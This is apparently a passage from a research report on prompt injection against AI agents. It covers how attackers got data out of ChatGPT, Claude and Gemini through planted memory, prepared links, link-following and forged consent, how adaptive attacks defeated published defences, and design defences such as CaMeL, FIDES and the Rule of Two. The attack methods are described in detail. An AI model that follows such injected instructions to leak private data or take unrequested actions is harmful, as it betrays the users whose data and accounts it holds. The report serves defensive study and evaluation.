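ZombieAgent also bypassed a restriction on ChatGPT's long-term memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connector such as Gmail, it couldn't use its memory in the same chat, which should have kept a stranger's email from planting anything there. But it could still read its memory first and then use the connector. Radware used a shared file to plant instructions in the memory, so that ChatGPT would open the attacker's email at the start of every exchange.

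### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's "Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents" (January 2026) explains a stricter rule, and a companion post, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), gives the reasoning. ChatGPT may fetch a web address automatically only if that exact address is in the index of an OpenAI crawler, which records public addresses and has no access to anyone's conversations. If the model has just written an address containing a user's private data, that address almost certainly won't be in the index.

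If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user before opening it. OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but decided this wasn't enough, partly because many respectable sites redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would get used to clicking through them. The index should produce fewer warnings, though users will probably still see them for very new pages and for links made for one person.

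This rule should stop ShadowLeak, and it makes ZombieAgent harder because the attacker has to get every prepared address into the index beforehand. Later, in August 2026, *The Framing Gap* reported that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while an OpenAI model tested outside the product leaked in up to 100% of attempts. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say whether the address check, the model or something else caused the difference.

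### How much data still gets out

The model can still choose which indexed address to open, and the attacker can see the choice from their server. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could prepare thousands. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this too.

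A request to one of N permitted addresses can still leak log2(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, that is about 5.2 bits per request. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. An attacker with 10 addresses needs six requests to extract it, one for each digit. With 1,000 addresses, each request can convey three digits, so two requests are enough.

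| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 256-bit secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 256 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 7 | 81 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 78 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 26 |

These are the fewest requests possible. They assume that the model converts the secret without mistakes and that the requests arrive in order.

The row for nine addresses matches Rehberger's test of url_safe in 2023. The check blocked three-quarters of his addresses but reduced the capacity of each request only from 5.2 bits to 3.2, because capacity depends on the logarithm of the number of addresses. A login code would have taken seven requests instead of four.

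Forbidding the model to write its own addresses achieves far more. A single address of 2,000 characters can hold about a page of text. An attacker who has to send the same page one character at a time needs some 2,000 requests, which is slow and easy to notice. In *Silent Egress*, splitting the data up also reduced the leak rate by 73%, although the split requests could get past a check that looked at each one in isolation. The restriction therefore makes it impractical to steal a whole mailbox, but an attacker can still steal short secrets such as login codes.

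Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should also refuse to open the same address twice in one session, or reuse a saved copy of the page. With 36 addresses, that would limit the leak to about 140 bits per session. If the requests also arrived out of order, the limit would be 36 bits, because the attacker would learn only which addresses the model had opened. Either limit would be too small for a 256-bit key but large enough for a login code.

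Radware had already found a partial workaround for such a limit. It gave each character a separate address for each position in the message, which kept the characters in order without repeating an address. Ten positions require 360 addresses, all of which would have to be in the index under OpenAI's newer rule, so the two limits work better together than alone.

### Anthropic's change to web_fetch

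Anthropic restricted web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages, in a different way. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message, a search result or a page it had fetched, so it couldn't open an address it had composed. Anthropic warned in its documentation that some risk remained.

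Willison (2026), who had admired this design, describes how Ayush Paul found a hole in it in July 2026. Paul built a website where each page linked to further pages, one for each letter. Claude spelt out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. In *The Read-Only Lie*, a personal blog post, dyb calculates that each page offered 27 links, or 4.75 bits per request, and that about 30 requests carried about 143 bits. Every page supplied new links, so the attack never reused an address and a ban on repeated addresses wouldn't have stopped it.

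Anthropic removed web_fetch's ability to follow links found in fetched pages. This stops every attack that needs those links, however the attacker words the instructions, but it also means Claude can no longer click through an online manual by itself. dyb proposes a milder rule that would let Claude follow links only on sites the user had named in that conversation. This would add one step for users, and a site they had named could still leak data.

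After the change, Claude can still choose among search results. An attacker with ten pages in one set of results would learn roughly 3.3 bits each time Claude fetched one of them, though getting ten pages into the results is harder than publishing a page of links. Products that other companies build with the tool may have a larger gap. According to the 2025 documentation, the tool could also fetch addresses that appeared in results from a developer's own tools, one of which might read email. If the tool can still do this, a list of prepared addresses in an email would get through, as it did in ZombieAgent. OpenAI's index would block the same list unless the attacker had got the addresses indexed.

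### Is a channel restriction superficial?

None of these address rules stopped the model from following a stranger's instructions, and dyb concludes that such patches don't fix the underlying problem. The post lists six leaks from Anthropic's products between October 2025 and July 2026, each through a different channel and patched separately. Every new tool adds possible channels, and even with web addresses closed off, the timing and order of requests can still leak data. Radware takes a similar view in a 2026 threat advisory, also called *ZombieAgent*, which describes vendors' safeguards as "largely rule-based and reactive". The advisory recommends monitoring what agents do, which is close to what Radware sells.

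Harms other than theft also remain. Radware altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the web address itself, and says a page may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

Willison defends channel restrictions by arguing that a defence which works 99% of the time is a failure in security, because attackers will find the other 1%. He would rather remove one part of the lethal trifecta altogether, usually the route for sending data out, because that is the easiest to remove. Unlike a filter or further training, a rule in ordinary code also works against instructions no one has thought of yet.

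Thacker and Miessler disagree about what counts as the flaw, and whether such a fix is superficial depends on that definition. If the flaw is that a model can write private data into a web address and send it, OpenAI's index removes the cause wherever ChatGPT applies it. But the index does not stop strangers from directing the model, which is the flaw under a broader definition. The earlier ban on altered addresses was superficial even under the narrower one, because the attacker could still get the same data out with a list of prepared links.

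The history of the ChatGPT leak mostly supports Willison. The address checks failed because the iPhone and Mac apps didn't use them, Deep Research had no equivalent, bing.com was exempt, and the attacker could supply the addresses. Engineers can fix all of these without solving prompt injection. But OpenAI took almost three years to go from Rehberger's report to a published rule, and new features kept creating gaps in the meantime. Rehberger still worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check. If one of them builds a feature that fetches web pages without it, the original leak returns in full, and an attacker no longer has to spell anything out letter by letter.

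## Testing whether a fix holds

Nobody would notice a gap like that until someone attacked the new feature. Vendors usually retest a product before they close a report, and the researcher who found the flaw often retries the attack afterwards. How much either learns depends on how much the retest differs from the original attack.

### Four tests, from easy to hard

The first test repeats the original attack on the same version of the same product. The tester should run the attack many times, because language models choose their words partly at random and a single failure may be luck. The tester should also confirm that the attack still worked just before the fix, because vendors update their models often and a new model may refuse the old wording while the flaw remains. Google's engineers separate the effect of a new defence from that of model updates by running the same simulated attacks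 on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Outsiders can't turn the defence off, so their retests are always harder to interpret.

The second test changes one step in the causal chain and leaves the others alone. If the reported wording fails but a paraphrase works, the fix only recognises the reported wording. If an image no longer carries data out but an ordinary link does, the fix only closed the image channel. If the tester changes every step at once and the attack works, they can't tell which part the fix missed.

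The third test is to repeat the attack through other routes. Text that reached the model in an email might also reach it in a shared file, a calendar entry or a web page, or through a different app, as happened with ChatGPT on the iPhone.

The last test is an adaptive attack. The tester learns as much as possible about the defence, attacks it, studies each failure and revises the attack. Setting a budget beforehand helps, because a failure to break the defence means little unless the reader knows how hard the tester tried. The tester should also measure how the fix affects normal use, since an assistant that refused every request would pass all four tests. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) records how often the product asks for the user's approval and how many ordinary tasks it still completes.

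Passing the first test says very little, because a superficial fix passes it by definition.

### How much a run of failed attacks proves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack with a low success rate per attempt can therefore still be likely to succeed if the attacker tries it many times.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

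By the same formula, an attack that fails in all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%, because an attack with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 3% the upper limit at 95% confidence, and dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 200 further attempts at that rate |
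|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |

By this measure, the 48 trials in which ChatGPT leaked nothing in *The Framing Gap* are compatible with a leak rate of around 6%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Resending one failed email 200 times may produce 200 failures, while an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so a constant rate describes the whole crowd fairly well. It may not describe any one attacker, because a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

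The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could make as many attempts as they liked and submit the promising ones for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, since contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. That bound is reasonable for a typical attacker, but a patient expert could well exceed it, because the average includes beginners.

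### Google Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have publicly run most of these tests on Gemini, Google's assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In the calendar attacks, the victim only had to ask about upcoming meetings and then reply to the answer. The researchers used their own accounts to demonstrate 14 outcomes, including opening a connected window, streaming the victim's video over Zoom and leaking the subject lines of emails. They rated ten of these outcomes as high risk or worse.

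Gemini already had a safeguard that stopped a calendar entry from immediately triggering an unrelated tool. The researchers bypassed it with delayed tool invocation, which Rehberger had published earlier. In this technique, the planted instruction takes effect only when the user next replies.

Nassi and colleagues reported all this to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had extended the list of sensitive actions that need the user's approval, tightened its handling of web addresses and deployed a content filter for injected instructions. In the full statement that the researchers published on its behalf, Google says it reran the original prompts and scenarios "along with numerous variations", but it doesn't describe the variations or give any success rates.

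Nassi and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months to defeat a good set of them. They based the estimate on a scoring scheme borrowed from car security and didn't check it by attacking the safeguards.

The next attack needed much less. On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, SafeBreach, a firm that sells security products, reported a new way past Gemini's defences. Yair had worked on the first study there. The firm published the new attack in June 2026 as *Gemini's Secret Affair*.

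The researcher first tried the known version of delayed tool invocation, and Gemini refused every time. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the flaw was fixed. The researcher then tried a new entry point, phone notifications from messaging apps, and worked out by trial and error that the new safeguard seemed to check whether the user's "yes" made sense as a reply to the last thing Gemini had said. The new version of the attack put a request for permission into the conversation in a form the user wouldn't notice, so a "yes" to something else counted as consent.

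This restored almost all the earlier effects, including control of home appliances and the Zoom stream. It also added some that the first study hadn't achieved, such as lasting changes to Gemini's memory and faked messages from the victim's own contacts. Another new safeguard, which checked web addresses against Google's list of unsafe sites, failed because an approved site could redirect the request. The researcher apparently needed no special hardware or inside knowledge. These results don't strictly refute the estimate by Nassi and colleagues, who scored a different set of safeguards from Google's, but they are a good reason to distrust untested estimates.

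According to SafeBreach, Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that it had stopped the attacks by improving its content filter, which made it better at recognizing malicious text. The variant had worked because Gemini inferred consent from a conversation that an attacker could write into, and a filter doesn't change that. A confirmation button that names the action and is displayed by ordinary code would remove this weakness.

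In January 2026 another security firm, Miggo, published a further attack that began with a calendar invitation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), text in the invitation led Gemini to summarise the user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event. The attacker could read that event in some companies' set-ups. Google's work on web addresses did not stop the attack, because the data never left through one.

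SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo's explanation that filters missed the text because a user might plausibly have made the same request. The approval step didn't help either. When Google described that step in 2025, it gave the example of deleting an event, and it apparently hadn't treated creating one as risky.

Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the first study. Google confirmed the finding and added protections, which the press reports don't describe. Miggo had used the same entry point as the first study but a different way to get data out, which is almost exactly the second test. An engineer who listed every Gemini action that shows data to another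 person might have found the calendar event before Miggo did.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Each Gemini study involves one product and a few researchers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

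The 12 defences took four approaches. Some added wording to the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others trained the model on known attacks, and a third group added a separate content filter. The last group relied on a check whose details the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules, and the rest dealt with prompt injection.

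All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it comes to working, keeps the best candidates and revises them. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to find helpful changes in wording;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model through trial and error;
- a search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising candidates;
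- a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The search results show most clearly what the usual kind of test misses. The team used scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. "Static" means the fixed attack text that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
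|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

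On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed against every defence, but it also failed with no defence. A developer who added any of these products and ran the standard test would have seen a perfect score and learnt nothing about the product. Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%. This is a real improvement, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would erase it.

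The median successful search for an attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries without a defence. Adding PIGuard raised the median to 46 but cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Keeping a defence secret helped a little. MELON runs each task a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, because those actions must come from the outside text. On one open model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had its description. A vendor that keeps its defence secret may gain a similar margin for a while, but SafeBreach worked out Gemini's rule from the outside.

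People still did better than the automated search. Contestants collectively beat all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search beat 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them attacked independently and the search had one run.

The study left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks can't work against them in most of the study's scenarios. Its results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack.

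### Newer tests

In later studies, adaptive attacks also succeed more often than static ones, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. Averaged over the defences, the success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, but by only 11.5 percentage points on another. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked strongest in the static test, which included MELON and PIGuard.

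*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only kind that held was a check in ordinary code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for enforcing rules outside the model. The task was probably easier than protecting a mailbox, though, because code can search for a few known secrets but has no list of everything private in someone's email.

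In the most recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in the Gray Swan competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is a result on the first test, because it comes from replaying old attacks against new models. To run the fourth test, the team built an attacker out of many AI agents that work in groups, share notes and build on one another's best attempts.

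The agents had to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading while it was booking a tutor. Using a harmless action makes the test more informative, because a model that refuses it has probably detected that the instruction didn't come from the user. If the action were sending out passwords, the model might refuse simply because it had learnt that passwords are sensitive.

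The strongest versions of this attacker still found injections that worked, even against the most robust models, and every target became much easier to fool as the attacking model improved. A fix that holds today may therefore fail against a better attacker, even if the product hasn't changed. The team had switched off the protections that Google adds around the model, so the results apply only to the Gemini model itself.

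Outside researchers can't easily repeat such tests. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most teams keep their attack software private to prevent misuse, and that the one reproducible open-source attacker rarely succeeds even against the previous generation of models. Vendors can therefore test their fixes much more thoroughly than the people who report the flaws can.

### Incomplete patches in ordinary software

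Vendors left fixes incomplete long before they used language models. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Frank Li and Vern Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes did not fully remove the flaw, and nearly 5% caused another problem. The true share of incomplete fixes is probably higher, because the study could count only those that somebody noticed.

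Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, studied flaws that attackers had exploited before the vendor had a patch. Of the 24 it reviewed from 2020, six were closely related to flaws already made public. Of the 18 from the first half of 2022, at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. These shares are much larger than 7%, but they are shares of exploited flaws, not of patches. Most patches may well be complete, since attackers look for the ones that aren't.

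Nobody has published a comparable count for AI-integrated products. The Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT histories can't be used to produce one, since researchers publish the bypasses they find but rarely write up the fixes they failed to bypass. Still, a rate as low as 7% would be surprising. A developer who fixes ordinary code can add the reported attack to an automatic test that gives the same result every time, and outsiders can read the change if the project is open source. Neither check is possible when a vendor retrains a content filter on its own servers.

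### The case for continual mitigation

Google and OpenAI don't claim to have a complete fix. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and both companies argue for continuing to add and update defences.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists the layers of defense around Gemini. Besides training the model to resist, Google filters incoming content, surrounds it with reminders to ignore planted instructions, removes outside images and suspicious links, asks the user to approve risky actions, and tells users when it has blocked something. Google argues that each layer makes an attack harder and more expensive, and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Removing outside images also blocks the route EchoLeak used to send data out, however the attacker words the email.

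Google's staff then reproduce each new attack, add it to a catalogue and use software to generate variants. They use one set of variants to retrain the filters and another to test them. In the meantime, a quick rule can block the reported attack. OpenAI has a similar cycle for its Atlas browser, built around an attacking model that it trains by reinforcement learning. Nolan reports that the model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI expects that a fast enough cycle will keep reducing the real risk.

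There is some evidence that this makes attacks harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, whereas fewer than 1% of the attacks collected there succeed against recent Gemini models. The comparison makes the newer models look more secure than they are, because the contestants hadn't tailored their attacks to them. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

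The benefit of adding layers is easy to overstate. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through all of them. Even then, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 18%. But layers that all try to recognise suspicious text tend to fail together, because an attacker can adjust one piece of text until it passes every layer. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Layers of different kinds should do better, though SafeBreach got past Gemini's consent check and its address check in the same attack.

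Google's test set is also limited, because every generated variant is based on an attack already in the catalogue. Holding back some of the variants shows whether a filter has learnt more than the exact examples it trained on. It doesn't show whether the filter would stop a new idea, as SafeBreach's trick with consent and Miggo's use of the calendar to get data out once were. Google also uses people and software to look for new attacks, but it publishes no success rates from any of these tests.

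Speed matters as well, and the Gemini cycle wasn't especially fast. About four months passed between the first report and Google's statement that it had deployed its mitigations, and almost three between SafeBreach's report and the improved filter. An attacker can also test attacks on a personal account, as both research teams did, and send the victim only the version that works. A defence that forces more attempts therefore slows the attacker but doesn't necessarily warn the victim. The vendor might notice the tests on its own servers, if it looks for them.

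Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Nolan that this kind of testing catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Google and OpenAI could agree and still be right to keep patching, because people already use these products and a filter that stops most attacks is better than none. The case for patching is strongest where a successful attack does limited, reversible damage, such as switching on a light in an empty room. It is much weaker for a login code or a private email, which nobody can take back once it has leaked. If a vendor can only make such leaks less likely, it has a good reason to deny the agent access to that information altogether.

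## Redesigning a product to remove a class of flaw

Removing an assistant's access to private email prevents it from leaking that email, but also makes it much less useful as an email assistant. A redesign can keep the access and use ordinary code to limit what the text in the mailbox can make the product do. Filters and training are meant to stop the model from obeying a stranger's instructions. Developers who redesign the product assume that the model will sometimes obey them anyway, so they limit what it can do when that happens.

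In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base such designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they ask which useful agents developers could build by limiting what each agent may do.

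### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is one such design. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

- The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program to carry out the request.
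- The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and returns text of its own. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the parts work together. A user asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this email also chooses the next action, so it may follow the instruction.

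In CaMeL, the planning model would write something like this before any model reads an email, assuming the user has supplied the manager's address:

```
emails  = search_mailbox("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(to = manager, body = summary)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails in a variable. The planning model never receives the variable's contents, so the attacker's email can't change the program.

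On the second line, the quarantined model reads all the emails and may well follow instructions the attacker put in them. But it can't send anything, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary. The interpreter records that the summary came from the emails.

Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the policy, which might, for example, allow private data to go only to people who have permission to read it. If the manager has permission to read these emails, the message goes out. Nothing goes to the attacker, because the program contains no other command to send an email.

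The manager may still receive a false summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss. A malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant take an extra action, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. As Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, the agent's choice and order of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. If the plan has branches, untrusted text can affect which branch the program takes but can't add new ones. CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter applies the developer's policies to every tool call.

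The policies matter because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to the address in Dana's latest email. The quarantined model has to find that address in untrusted text. If an attacker can trick it into returning the attacker's address instead, the program will run exactly as written and send the summary to the attacker.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, using agents that ran on GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL, 25.0% against CaMeL with no policies, and 23.1% with ordinary policies. They never succeeded against a strict version that also tracked implicit flows. In an implicit flow, an untrusted value determines whether an action happens without being part of the action, as when a program pays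 an invoice if an email says the goods have arrived. Most attacks that got past the ordinary policies probably worked this way, since tracking implicit flows stopped them.

CaMeL's guarantees also rest on several assumptions:

- The request really comes from the user. In SearchLeak, a web address supplied the prompt, so CaMeL would have given the attacker's text to the planning model. The same would happen if a user unknowingly pasted malicious text into a request.
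- The tool descriptions are honest. Anyone who can write a tool's description can influence the plan.
- The interpreter controls every way in which the product can act. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in the answer, so checking only the tool calls might not have stopped it. For its tests, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer.
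- The policies, and the records of where data came from, are correct.
- The agent works alone.

### When one agent calls another

The last assumption fails in many newer products, because a coordinating agent hands parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants over Slack.

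The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly kept the applicant data in a variable that their planning models never saw. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. Tenable had found much the same fault in ChatGPT, where text from the isolated page-reading model went straight to the main model.

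Protecting each agent more carefully would not help. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, a system of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool can call another agent, some request will lead it to include the tool's result in its instructions to that agent. Otherwise, the agent above it receives the result and can include it in a second instruction.

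Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter refuses to run any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
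|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every successful attack on individually protected agents used boundary laundering. One of the researchers works at AI Sequrity Company, but the proof doesn't depend on test results.

These rates are far below the 25% for false data because these attacks planted instructions, which CaMeL blocks even without policies. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set, also recorded success rates below 10% against CaMeL.

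Tests have a different role for CaMeL than for a filter. CaMeL's protection comes from an argument about its design, so a test mainly checks that the code does what the argument requires. The multi-agent attack succeeded because the argument covered only one agent.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES, a design that attaches labels to data. Its planning model chooses one action at a time and can see some of the results, so it can adapt as it goes, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program in advance.

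Each piece of data has a label for integrity (whether it is trusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Anything the product derives from several pieces of data gets the stricter combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one email, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

One untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted.

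Ordinary code then checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Developers can relax this for individual inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body. Another policy allows the agent to send data only if everyone who can see the destination has permission to read it. This second policy limits the harm an injection can do, but doesn't stop the injection from directing the agent.

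Once the planning model in a step-by-step agent has read a stranger's email, everything it does afterwards is labeled untrusted, and the policy blocks most useful actions. FIDES therefore puts a result into a hidden variable whenever reading it would make the label stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents.

If the planning model needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model whose answer must fit a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it, though the answer could still be wrong.

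FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. Much of the protection therefore comes from the policies, as it did when attackers planted false data in CaMeL.

Costa and colleagues also compared FIDES with a basic agent under the same policies. FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because the policies blocked it less often. When the policy checks were turned off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

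FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that the agent doesn't copy secret data directly to anywhere an attacker can see. Someone who can watch which tools the agent uses, and in what order, might still learn a little about that data. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing. Preventing all such leaks would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

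### Simpler patterns

Not every product needs an interpreter that tracks each value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, some of which take little work to build:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a malicious request could select the wrong action |
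| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
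| Code then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | The planning model writes a full program before reading untrusted text | Corrupt values and influence which branch runs |
| Context minimisation | Code removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the step that reads the request |

The choice depends on the product. A customer service chatbot that only finds a customer's last order or opens the password settings loses little by using an action selector, because it doesn't need to act on what it reads.

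A product that collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department could use map-reduce, with a separate model checking each file and returning only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still trick the product into sending it to accounts, but it couldn't affect how the product handled any other file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could achieve the same thing by submitting a real invoice.

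Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule for deciding which products need this kind of protection. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

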